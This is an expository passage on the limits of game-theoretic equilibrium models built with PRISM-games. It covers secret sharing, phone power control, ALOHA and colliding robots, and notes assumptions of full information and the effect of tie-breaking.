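None of these studies compares a computed equilibrium with the behaviour of real robots, phones, investors or people sharing secrets. The modellers decide in advance which agents are rational, honest or faulty, and what each of them wants. In the secret-sharing model, the rational agent cheats when α is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because learning the secret alone is worth twice as much as learning it with everyone else. It would be 0.41 if learning it alone were worth three times as much, and 0.59 if it were worth one and a half times as much.

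The players in these models also see the whole state. In the power control equilibrium, each phone knows how much energy the other has left, and in the ALOHA model each user knows how long the others still have to wait. Real devices usually don't have this information. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' plans for future work include strategies for players who see only part of the state.

Even fully informed players may follow different equilibria, like the radio users who each wait for the other. Two robots with a short deadline have the same problem, because PRISM-games breaks ties in favour of the first player in the model. If two companies each program one robot and list their own robot first, each company gets an equilibrium in which its own robot takes the diagonal. On a 5-by-5 grid, the robots then crash in the central cell with probability about 0.32.
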